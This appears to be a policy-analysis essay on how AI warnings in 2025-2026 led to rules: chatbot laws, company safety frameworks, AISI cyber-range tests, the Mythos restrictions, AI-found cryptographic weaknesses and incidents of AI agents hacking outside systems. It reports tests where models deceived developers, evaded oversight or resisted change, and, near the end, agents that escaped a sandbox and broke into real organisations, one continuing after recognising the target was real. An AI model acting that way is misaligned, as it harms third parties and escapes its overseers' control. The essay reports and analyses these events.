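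Congress was slower than the states and had not passed a law on companion chatbots by the end of 2025. *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026) reports that a House subcommittee approved the SAFE Bots Act by voice vote. The bill would stop chatbots from posing as doctors or therapists and require them to tell minors they are AI. In December, 42 attorneys general also wrote to 13 chatbot companies, citing deaths and hospitalisations, to demand safety tests, warning labels and independent audits by 16 January. The letter can't force the companies to carry out audits, but the attorneys general can sue.

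Meanwhile, more children were using chatbots. In November 2026, Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, found in *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* that children were more likely than adults to use them, and that both groups turned to them for companionship.

### Why these incidents led to rules

A named victim probably helped prompt action in the school deepfake and chatbot cases, but was not essential. Most people in Grok's images were anonymous to the public, and the New Hampshire calls wronged voters more than they wronged the president whose voice they copied. An easily understood cause was a more consistent factor than a named victim. Anyone can understand that a user typed a request and a machine produced a fake nude. Where the cause was more disputed, as with the chatbot-related deaths, legislators mostly settled for disclosures and referrals.

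The remedies were also narrow, which limited opposition. Phone companies wanted the FCC's ruling, and Meta backed the Take It Down Act. In December 2025, when Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge burdensome state AI laws, his adviser David Sacks promised to spare those that protect children online. But companies still resisted some remedies. Greens/EFA, the Green group in the European Parliament, says industry lobbying endangered the nudification ban, and the fate of AB 1064 shows how quickly companies resist again when a remedy threatens a product.

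These features tended to occur together, so a handful of cases can't show how much each contributed. Existing law explains the speed at least as well. The FCC only had to interpret a statute and Britain only had to bring one into force, while the Take It Down Act took 19 months despite almost no opposition in Congress. New laws also weren't always faster than responses to less personal warnings. Biden's executive order came eleven months after ChatGPT's release, and California took about as long to enact SB 243 after Garcia sued.

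The rules that followed mostly address harm that has already happened to somebody. A company could label its chatbots, remove fake nudes within 48 hours and block requests to make them, and still train a model with dangerous abilities that nobody has yet misused. The EU's ban requires safeguards before a system goes on sale, but only against sexual images. California needed a separate law to regulate the developers of frontier models, and Newsom signed it two weeks before SB 243.

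## Safety tests and expert reports, from company thresholds to state laws

Companies and governments also test AI models for dangerous abilities that nobody has misused yet. The published results are the nearest thing in AI to a pure graded warning, because experts can dispute each one and no disaster has settled the matter. Some companies promised to add safeguards if a test result reached a given threshold. Between September 2025 and July 2026, three American states enacted laws on catastrophic risks from AI.

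### Anthropic's first trigger

A safety framework is a company's published plan for linking test results to precautions. For each dangerous ability, it sets a threshold and the safeguards a model needs once it reaches that threshold. Anthropic published its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It works like the capital triggers in banking, except that the company writes the rule, runs the tests and judges the results.

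Anthropic released its early models under basic protections called AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2). The next level, ASL-3, is mainly for models that could seriously help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic must adopt the stricter protections if a model reaches that threshold, or if it has not yet determined that the model is far enough below it.

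That second condition matters a lot when the evidence is weak. Suppose tests suggest a 20% chance that a model has passed the threshold. A company that adds safeguards only when it is 95% sure of danger will do nothing, but one that adds them unless it is 95% sure of safety will act, because any chance of danger above 5% is enough.

On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 as its first model with ASL-3 protections, without having determined that the model needed them. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company had prepared them because it thought its next models increasingly likely to reach the threshold for requiring them. Anthropic trained filters to monitor conversations and block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It also adopted more than 100 security controls to prevent theft of the model's weights. One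 limits how fast data can leave the company's computers. Because the weights are so large, copying them would then take a long time, which gives staff a chance to notice.

Anthropic therefore strengthened its safeguards without an incident or proof of danger. But this was a fairly easy case, since the filters needed only moderate extra computing power and the company could remove the protections if later tests were reassuring. Eight days earlier, on 14 May, it had also made the security standard easier to meet. The standard already excluded theft by highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, and Anthropic extended the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state. It called this a minor revision, though employees with access are among the people best placed to steal a model.

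### OpenAI's ratings

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical. A High model could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and needs adequate safeguards before release. A Critical model could open new routes, and also needs safeguards during development. A group of senior staff advises on whether the safeguards are adequate, but OpenAI's leaders can reject the advice.

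In July 2025 OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a model that carries out tasks on a computer, as High for biology, meaning that it could help a novice cause severe biological harm. The company had no definitive evidence that the model could do this, but it chose to be cautious. It did the same with GPT-5 the next month. In February 2026 it released the first model it treated as High for cyber attacks.

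The next rating disrupted more of the company's work. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out a Critical cyber rating for Astra, a model still in development. A model is Critical if, without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on them. OpenAI had reached this conclusion only the night before. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and extended its monitoring to everything the model did as an agent.

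OpenAI also paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, but the test result may not have been the reason. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) mentions both the Astra finding and an earlier incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) links the pause to the incident alone. The steps of 7 August concerned Astra specifically, so they are better evidence of the effect of a test result alone. They also required substantial computing power, as OpenAI estimates that its monitoring uses about 20% as much as the work it monitors.

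OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September and, according to its *Safety overview* (2026), released Astra broadly two days later. It initially limited the most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers. The rating delayed the release but did not prevent it, because the framework lets OpenAI decide when safeguards have reduced the risk enough. In the company's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into prohibited cyber work, up from 59% for its predecessor. Readers could see that figure as great progress or as evidence that about one in twelve attempts still succeeds before any other safeguard applies.

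Outside test results were also open to interpretation. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports that the model solved 39% of hard challenges, compared with 17% for its predecessor, but that neither model solved any in the top category.

### Thresholds that moved

A company can change the triggers it sets for itself. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework, saying it would handle persuasion risks through other policies. It also allowed itself to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

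Anthropic made a bigger change in February 2026. According to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, its old policy included a commitment to pause development if the company could not put the required safeguards in place. Anthropic dropped this commitment and, Firstpost reports, cited stronger competition and a lack of effective regulation.

Anthropic (2026) says it had hoped that when a model reached a threshold, the evidence would persuade other companies and governments to act. Instead, its models entered what it calls a "zone of ambiguity". They passed most of the quick biology tests, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the passes did not show that the risk was high. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models are available before such studies finish.

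Anthropic had acted anyway, but a company that is unsure whether its own model is dangerous has a weak case for asking others to act. Anthropic also thought that some of the strictest safeguards might be impossible without help from governments. Similarly, the students in Barrett and Dannenberg's study stopped contributing enough when they did not know where the danger point was. Anthropic's new policy separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and promises regular public reports on the risks.

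Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, complains in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the requirements changed somewhat "when inconvenient". The timing of the insider exclusion supports that complaint. Some revisions were more defensible, such as the 2024 change from testing every three months to every six, which Anthropic said would avoid rushed tests. Outsiders will struggle to tell whether a change is an honest correction or merely convenient as long as the company that benefits from it also decides whether to make it.

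### Expert reports and the "collective shrug"

Governments have also tried to combine the evidence from many tests, as the IPCC does for climate change. After the Bletchley summit, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio led an international group of experts in writing a review of AI's abilities and risks. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) coordinated the work and published an interim version in May 2024. The first full International AI Safety Report followed in January 2025 and the second in February 2026.

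The 2025 report described an "evidence dilemma" for governments. If they act early, they may adopt measures that turn out to be useless, but if they wait for conclusive evidence, they may be unprepared when the danger arrives. The reports leave that choice to governments and do not recommend particular policies. Binding rules are hard to trace to the reports, but such reports can also have influence through the people who write them. Bengio, for example, helped lead the drafting of the EU's code of practice for developers of the most powerful models, published in July 2025.

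In tests from 2024 to 2026, companies, AISI and others found that models sometimes deceived their developers, cheated, tried to avoid being changed or evaded oversight. These findings were especially open to dispute. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model yet, meaning the one most likely to behave as intended. On 28 September, AISI reported that in simulations Astra attempted unauthorised attacks on software suppliers more often than earlier OpenAI models had. The two statements could both be true, since the tests covered different situations, but legislators can't draw a simple conclusion from them about how safe the model is.

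In *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that the world responded with "a collective shrug" when AIs were caught lying to their creators or trying to escape. People had once expected such behavior to cause a sensation, but it was rare, it appeared in contrived tests, and the models were perhaps only playing a role. Developers also had a reason to play it down. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that clearer warnings will come in time, because an AI weak enough to be harmless may never do anything unambiguously alarming.

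Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect disasters to prompt much action either. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, companies might conclude that the world needed better AI for defence. *The Lemoine Effect*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, adds that early alarms can weaken later ones. It is named after Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who was ridiculed for claiming that a chatbot was sentient. The most easily alarmed person raises a concern too soon, and others rightly dismiss it but keep dismissing it after the technology has improved.

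This resembles the cry-wolf effect in the Berlin experiments, but may be worse. The alarms in those experiments stayed equally reliable, while warnings about AI could become more reliable as models become more capable, so people who learned to ignore them in 2022 would be relying on an outdated estimate. Yudkowsky and Soares give examples of the effect but don't measure it. OpenAI's precautionary biology ratings in 2025 did not stop it from reacting to the Astra result within a day, although its safety staff have more reason to keep paying attention than the public does.

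The description of a shrug fits the US federal government in 2025 quite well. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that discussion of AI safety had yet to gain real traction at the federal level. The description fits the states less well, since California enacted a law within weeks of the book's publication.

### The cyber-range result of December 2026

AISI's cyber tests are the clearest series of graded warnings. One measure is the length of the tasks that models can complete reliably, counted in the time a human would need. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI cut its estimate of how long this length takes to double from eight months to 4.7. That raises the implied growth from about 2.8 times a year to almost six. AISI also runs cyber ranges, simulated company networks that a model tries to break into.

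| Date | AISI's finding |
|---|---|
| November 2025 | Task length doubles about every 8 months |
| February 2026 | Task length doubles about every 4.7 months |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview completes a weakly defended range in 3 of 10 attempts |
| December 2026 | Two OpenAI models solve the hardest range in every completed run |

AISI spent five months building its hardest cyber range, Zero Energy, and did not deliberately include a way to break in. On 1 December, it published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), which reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, while both newer models found routes that the institute had not intended. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) gives the scores as 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra and 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra. The newer model typically took about 15 hours and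 cost $168. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected the range to last much longer.

Luck is unlikely to explain the result, since a model that succeeded three times in four would succeed 12 times in a row only about 3% of the time. People can dispute how much the result shows about real attacks. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that the institute had disabled the models' cyber safeguards. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the newer model a head start. These conditions limit what the test shows about public users attacking a company, but they would matter less if somebody stole the model or got around its safeguards.

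Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which had reviewed the range's design, immediately told organisations to reassess their defences (*A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, 2026). Official advice counts only as attention, but a few days is too short to expect a law.

### From a veto to SB 53

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024. The bill would have required developers of the most powerful models to prevent catastrophic harm and to be able to shut a model down completely. According to CSIS, it would also have placed duties on auditors and on companies that rent out computing power. Many technology companies opposed it.

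Governor Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He agreed with its author, Senator Scott Wiener, that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe". But he objected that the bill focused only on the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it was not based on an empirical analysis of how AI was developing. He commissioned a group of experts to advise on better rules.

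The group's *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, published in June 2025, recommended more transparency, incident reporting, whistleblower protection, and outside testing. The group wrote that evidence of weapons risks and of models escaping control had grown in the three months since its draft, and cited the companies' own test reports. The report is the clearest route by which published test results reached lawmakers. Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener, exactly a year after the veto, and his office said the law built on the report's recommendations.

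New York and Illinois followed. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, from the Future of Privacy Forum, compares the three laws.

| Law | Signed | Deadline for reporting serious incidents | Maximum fine per violation | Independent audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | September 2025 | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million | Optional |
| New York RAISE Act | December 2025 | 72 hours | $3 million for repeat violations | Optional |
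| Illinois SB 315 | July 2026 | 72 hours | $3 million for repeat violations | Required every year from 2028 |

All three laws require large developers to publish a safety framework. SB 53, in force since January 2026, also lets California's attorney general seek fines from a company that breaks its own framework, which makes a voluntary promise enforceable and puts the law on the top rung. The RAISE Act and SB 315 take effect in January 2027. Developers still choose their own thresholds under all three laws, none of which bans a model because of a test result. SB 53 did not stop Anthropic from dropping its pause commitment less than two months after the law took effect. The company meets the law's requirements through a separate document.

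FPF notes that under the state laws a serious incident can also include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls. The tests probably helped to define that category but did not create it, since SB 1047 had already covered models acting without a user's request.

### Did the tests produce the laws?

Within AI, SB 53 best supports the view that graded evidence can lead to a binding rule without a single alarm. No AI catastrophe came before it, and no obvious event explains its timing. DeepSeek's success had mostly strengthened arguments against regulation, and California addressed the chatbot-related deaths in a separate law.

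However, the law became milder as the evidence became more worrying. SB 1047 was the toughest of these bills, and legislators passed it before most of the test results that the experts later cited. SB 53 has no shutdown requirement. According to CSIS, legislators added compulsory outside audits to SB 53 in July 2025 and then removed them, and New York dropped them from the RAISE Act after fierce opposition. The evidence may have helped a law pass, but industry opposition better explains how little the law demanded.

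The later bills also succeeded because they added little burden for the leading companies, which were already publishing frameworks. Anthropic endorsed SB 53. CSIS concludes that modest bills which mirrored industry practice became law while the strictest ones failed. On this view, the company frameworks mattered mainly because they showed legislators a rule that developers could accept. That would still be an effect of companies acting early on weak evidence, but a different one from legislators reading the test results and becoming alarmed.

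The release of ChatGPT, an earlier alarm, also played a part. Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, a little over 14 months later, and the bill used the computing threshold from Biden's executive order. The legislature was therefore already working on the subject when the test results arrived. Federal politics also mattered, because in July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year ban on state AI laws that would have discouraged states from acting.

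Illinois is harder to interpret. Its legislature approved SB 315 after Anthropic restricted access to Mythos in April 2026, and kept the mandatory audits that California and New York had dropped. Alarm over Mythos may have made a stricter law possible, but Illinois could also go further more easily because two larger states had already accepted the basic requirements.

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill modeled on the state laws. It included similar duties and added checks by licensed auditors every six months. It would also have barred states for three years from regulating the development of AI models. By early December Congress had not passed it or any other law on frontier models.

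## Claude Mythos and the cryptography findings

Twice in 2026, AI companies told the US government about a dangerous new ability while withholding the means to use it. In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at breaking into software, and gave it only to selected organisations. In December, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed they had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet, but did not say which. Officials reacted more strongly to these disclosures than to most earlier test results, although neither followed a known attack.

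### Washington before Mythos

The Trump administration had spent its first year removing rules on AI. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) quotes the administration's July 2025 action plan, which treated AI as a race with China and called for dismantling "unnecessary regulatory barriers". In October 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of using fear to win regulation that suited it.

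Relations got worse in early 2026, when Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon declared the company a "supply chain risk". Bailey (2026), in *A New AI Model Just Changed the Cybersecurity Game. Washington Wasn’t Ready*, argues that this helps explain why Mythos caught the administration off guard, because a company can't easily brief a government that has labelled it a security threat.

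However, the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had completed more than 40 evaluations by early May, some on unreleased models, according to *Trump's AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did* (Goldman, 2026). Like the Fed before 2008, the government had staff who could recognize the warning signs but no agreed plan for responding to them.

### From a withheld model to a ban

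Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April. Through Project Glasswing, it gave technology, financial and security organisations access so that they could repair flaws before attackers had similar tools. *The AI Safety Executive Order That Wasn't* (Lee, 2026) describes Glasswing as a $100 million coalition. On 30 April the administration blocked its expansion.

In early May the Center for AI Standards and Innovation announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, adding to its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. That same week Politico reported that a draft executive order included a pre-release review of the most capable models. On 6 May Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, said companies should release such models only after they had been "proven safe", like a new drug. By that evening the White House chief of staff, Susie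 Wiles, had distanced the administration from the idea. Bailey says the whole episode lasted 48 hours.

The next draft was much weaker. Companies could choose to share a model with the government up to 90 days before release, and the draft ruled out licences and penalties. Trump was due to sign it on 21 May but cancelled the signing after Sacks, who had left his White House post in March, objected by phone. Trump said the order would get in the way of America's lead over China.

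On 2 June he signed a version that cut the period to 30 days. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) reports that Sacks dropped his opposition after this change. The order lets the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, decide which models are advanced enough for review. It also creates a clearinghouse where AI developers and operators of critical infrastructure can jointly fix software flaws.

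A week later Anthropic launched Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a version with stronger safeguards for general use. On 12 June the Commerce Department used its export-control powers to bar all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from both models. In response, Anthropic shut off both models for everyone.

Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that the directive followed concerns raised by Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy. According to Anthropic, the government believed that someone had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the flaw was narrow and that models already on the market posed the same risk, but outsiders can't settle the dispute without the details.

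Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that the government soon began to back down, letting selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June. It lifted the directive on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to the public the next day.

| Date in 2026 | Step | Rung of the response ladder |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic restricts Mythos Preview | Voluntary, by the company |
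| Early May | Three more companies agree to testing | Voluntary |
| 5–6 May | Officials float mandatory review, then back away | Attention |
| 21 May | Trump cancels the signing | Attention |
| 2 June | Trump signs an order for 30-day reviews | Voluntary for companies |
| 12 June | Commerce bars foreign nationals from two models | Binding |
| 30 June | Commerce lifts the directive | Binding rule ends after 18 days |

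Trump's order came eight weeks after Anthropic's announcement, while Biden's 2023 order came eleven months after ChatGPT. But Biden's order had required some companies to report their test results, whereas Trump's only invited them to take part. Trump's order also told agencies to build a testing process without saying how they would staff it. One of them, the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA, had lost a third of its employees under Trump.

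The directive went further because, like the ruling on AI robocalls, it relied on powers that officials already had. But Commerce improvised it before the agencies could have set up the new testing process, and it cut off allied defenders who were using the models to find flaws in their own systems. The European Union lost access only days after Anthropic had offered it.

A voluntary scheme can also put more pressure on companies than its place on the ladder suggests. In late June OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners, reportedly at the government's request. OpenAI had a strong reason to agree, because it had just seen the government take a competitor's product off the market.

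### How much did Mythos cause?

Hassett named Mythos as the first model the proposed process was meant to handle. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, also dates the change in Washington to the announcement of Mythos, and notes that Representative Lori Trahan said the model led her to support a federal AI bill.

But Mythos may not have prompted everything officials proposed that spring. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* describes a plan for the Pentagon to lead safety tests of models used by federal, state and local governments. Two sources said the plan was fairly far along, and one said work on it had begun before Mythos. The claim about timing rests on that one anonymous source, and testing models the government uses is narrower than reviewing every powerful model before release. Many of the proposed ideas also resembled those in the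 order Trump had revoked, so officials did not have to invent a policy.

Klare adds two other influences, the Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic and evidence that advanced models were getting around their developers' controls. The quarrel better explains the memorandum on military AI that came after the 2 June order, also in early June, and required agencies to end contracts with suppliers that repeatedly acted against administration policy. The quarrel does not explain why the order itself focused on hacking.

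The cancelled signing is the best test of what the alarm could do by itself. Mythos was no less capable on 21 May than on 2 June, but the length of the review and the position of an influential opponent changed in those twelve days. Mythos probably explains why a president who had scrapped testing rules was considering any such order, while domestic politics explains why the order was so undemanding.

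A tip about Fable 5 was the immediate cause of the 12 June directive. Researchers often find ways around a model's safeguards, and governments do not normally respond by withdrawing the model. Two months of worry about Mythos had made this case seem more serious. The administration's feud with Anthropic may also have contributed, though the administration's allies deny it.

### How a point on a curve became an alarm

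Before Mythos, Britain's AI Security Institute had been reporting rapid growth in models' hacking abilities since 2025, and OpenAI had released its first model rated High for cyber attacks in February. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence on Mythos in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). It found that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend in turning software flaws into working attacks, but that the practical gain in discovering flaws was unclear.

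Arriving seven months ahead of the trend is a real jump. The institute estimates that the length of tasks models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, so seven months of progress multiplies that length by about 2.8. But somebody following the trend would have expected a comparable model by about November, so officials were reacting to a problem that had arrived early and would have needed a policy for it by the end of the year anyway.

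Defenders reported more practical benefit than you might expect from Epoch's verdict on discovery. Bailey cites Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, which said its team used Mythos to fix more security bugs in April than in the previous 15 months combined. The count does not show how serious the bugs were, or how many Mozilla would have found with the same effort and an older model, so it is compatible with Epoch's verdict.

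The way Anthropic disclosed this result probably did much to turn it from one more point in a gradual trend into an alarm. When a company publishes a worrying score and sells the model anyway, readers can assume the score doesn't matter much. Anthropic gave up sales, at least for a while, which made its warning more believable. It also made the warning much easier to understand, because even a minister who has never heard of a cyber range can understand that a company thinks its own product is too dangerous to sell.

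Withholding a model is not enough to make governments act. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, a text generator, because it feared misuse. It released the model nine months later, and no government had restricted it in the meantime. The feared harm then was mostly fake text, whereas with Mythos officials could picture an attacker shutting down a hospital or freezing a payment network.

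The audience was also different. Security agencies understand how useful a software flaw can be, and they had their own reasons to want the model. Chatham House mentions reports that Anthropic engineers were helping the NSA use Mythos against foreign adversaries while the company fought the Pentagon in court. Agencies that want a technology for themselves more readily believe that an enemy would want it too. Their interest also makes their reaction a poor measure of the danger to the public.

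Some people thought Anthropic had exaggerated. Yann LeCun, Meta's former head of AI research, blamed the June directive on "ridiculous fear mongering" by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had called for mandatory outside testing two days before the directive. Anthropic stood to gain from a reputation for building the most powerful models. But the directive took two of its main products off the market, which makes a pure publicity stunt less likely, although the company may have misjudged how the government would react.

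The alarm spread beyond Mythos. Within about a month of the Mythos announcement, OpenAI released a limited preview of a similar model, GPT-5.5-Cyber. In June, intelligence agencies from the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned business leaders about frontier AI in general. NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn* reports that the agencies said the timeline was months, not years. Mythos seems to have drawn attention to the whole trend, much as an alarm in the imaginary office could lead staff to reconsider signs they had dismissed.

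### Private warnings about encryption

The second case, which began in private, concerns encryption. Much internet encryption depends on mathematical problems that are easy to set and very hard to solve. RSA, a common system, relies on the difficulty of recovering two large prime numbers from their product, even though multiplying them is easy. A large quantum computer could solve some of these problems, so the US standards agency NIST has approved "post-quantum" replacements based on different mathematics. A better mathematical method could also weaken the old systems, even without a quantum computer.

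*Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, which Anthropic published in July 2026, describes how the company's researchers used Mythos Preview to weaken HAWK, a proposed post-quantum method for digital signatures, and to attack a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher for scrambling data with a shared key. Neither attack affected systems in use, but they showed that AI could make advances in cryptography, as one would expect of an early warning sign.

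Officials were hearing more than the public. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that since the summer Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had been telling the government that they were progressing faster than they expected. The companies had not broken the encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause the work. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) relays a *New York Times* report that the NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to leave any further research to a small team that would coordinate with the agency. The request came before rumours of a broken cipher spread online.

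If these accounts are right, the government responded to private, incomplete evidence before any public alarm. The companies had the expertise to judge the evidence, and they could explain it directly to an agency that understood it. A request for a pause is also easier to make than a law. But both accounts rest on unnamed sources, and neither the NSA nor the companies had confirmed the request by 4 December.

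### A week of mixed messages

The public warnings arrived within a few days of one another.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 November | Anthropic publishes a theoretical attack on post-quantum encryption |
| 2 December | NSA tells operators of the most sensitive US networks to speed up their switch to post-quantum encryption |
| 3 December | Britain confirms a separate discovery affecting encryption in use |
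| 5 December | Anthropic and OpenAI issue a joint statement |
| 6 December | Reuters reports that the NSA is considering restrictions on research |

In a notice reproduced in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026), the NSA called the discoveries and quantum computing together "a significant threat". The same day, the NSA and two other agencies said that recent advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat". Eight technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, backed the switch. A cryptographer quoted in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto) called such a warning from the NSA "quite rare".

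The two official messages can both be true. Spies can copy encrypted files now and read them once somebody breaks the encryption. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agency needs three years to replace its encryption and that its files must stay secret for ten years. A file sent just before the switch ends must stay secret until year 13, so the agency has to start at least 13 years before anybody can break the old encryption. A discovery that brings that date closer can be urgent even if no attack is possible today.

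Few readers could have worked that out from the notices. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, explains that people were confusing two separate findings. Anthropic's published work described an attack on post-quantum algorithms, the type the NSA was telling everyone to adopt, but cryptographers did not consider the attack practical. The secret findings concerned older encryption still in use. Without details, people online speculated that banks might be days from disaster. Cryptocurrencies fell sharply and shares in cybersecurity companies rose. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, quote a US official telling people they did not need to hoard food.

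Britain's National Cyber Security Centre gave the clearest confirmation of the discovery, which it had learned about from the United States through classified channels. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, reports that its technology chief, Ollie Whitehouse, called the discovery "new" and "valid" but saw no immediate threat. According to The News International's *Britain says AI advances pose encryption threat* (2026), the prime minister's office agreed with the NSA's assessment. Yet Britain kept its existing timetable, under which organisations should move their highest-priority systems by the end of 2030, and Whitehouse stressed only that the deadlines were not optional.

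In the joint statement of 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies said they would finish moving their own systems to post-quantum encryption in the first half of 2027, instead of several years later. They had also restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks. But they argued against slowing legitimate research, because adversaries could make similar discoveries.

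On the response ladder, the companies' new deadline is a voluntary commitment, and the NSA's notice is official advice. The NSA might well have urged operators to hurry in December without any AI discovery. Trump had signed an order in June to speed up the move to post-quantum encryption, and Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, points out that systems handling national security information already faced a deadline of 1 January. Without the discovery, though, the NSA probably would not have used such strong terms or had eight companies ready to support it that night.

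### What December leaves open

By 7 December nobody outside a small circle knew which algorithms were affected, or whether the discoveries broke them or only weakened them, so outsiders could not judge whether the NSA had reacted too strongly or too weakly. Accounts of the pause conflicted. VandeHei was unsure whether every company had complied, while Soghoian (2026), citing Reuters in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, described the NSA as having already imposed a shutdown. Soghoian thought that stopping the research was unwise and would not work, and that cryptographers should be briefed and free to speak.

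Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026) cites two people who said the NSA was considering sweeping restrictions. The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work* lists security clearances for sensitive research and limits on what commercial users could do with AI models as possible restrictions. Either could replace a request with a binding rule, but the NSA had adopted neither.

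Early verdicts on Mythos call for caution. On 29 May, eight days after Trump cancelled the signing of the order, Lee concluded that federal AI safety regulation was on "indefinite hold", but Trump signed the order four days later.

Secrecy is a longer-lasting problem for anyone comparing warnings. VandeHei reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models without telling the public. If so, the public record may be missing some of the strongest responses to graded warnings.

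## AI agents that hacked outside systems

This case had real victims, unlike Claude Mythos and the cryptography findings. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that models it was testing had broken into another company's systems. The models were working as agents, carrying out long tasks without a person directing each step. Over the next two months, AI companies and outside researchers reported dozens more incidents, most of them less serious. Because the alarm came first, instead of following years of weak signs as in many earlier cases, it is easier to see what the later reports added.

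### From one break-in to dozens

On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had escaped a sandbox, a closed testing environment, and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI was measuring the models' hacking ability with some of their usual safeguards turned down, and the models went looking for the test answers. Hugging Face had detected and stopped the intrusion, and had announced it the week before. OpenAI called the incident "unprecedented" and soon paused training for two weeks.

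The disclosure prompted Anthropic to begin reviewing 141,006 of its own test runs on 23 July. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents, all found by the next day, in which the company's models had got into the systems of real organisations. The earliest dated from April. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed. In the worst case, a model obtained login details and access to several hundred rows of a company's data, and continued even after identifying the company as real in its reasoning. Another model published harmful software that ran on 15 real systems. The third and newest model stopped when it concluded that its target was real.

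More cases followed in August and September.

| Made public in 2026 | Incident | What complicates it |
|---|---|---|
| 21 July | OpenAI models break into Hugging Face | OpenAI had reduced their safeguards |
| 30 July | Anthropic models get into three organisations | The tests were online by mistake |
| 4 August | Anthropic and OpenAI models take 19 actions against outside people and services | Britain's AISI had let them use the internet |
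| 4 August | An OpenAI model breaks into a real website | Same faulty test environment as Anthropic's cases |
| 5 August | A Meta model breaks into another company | Same fault again |
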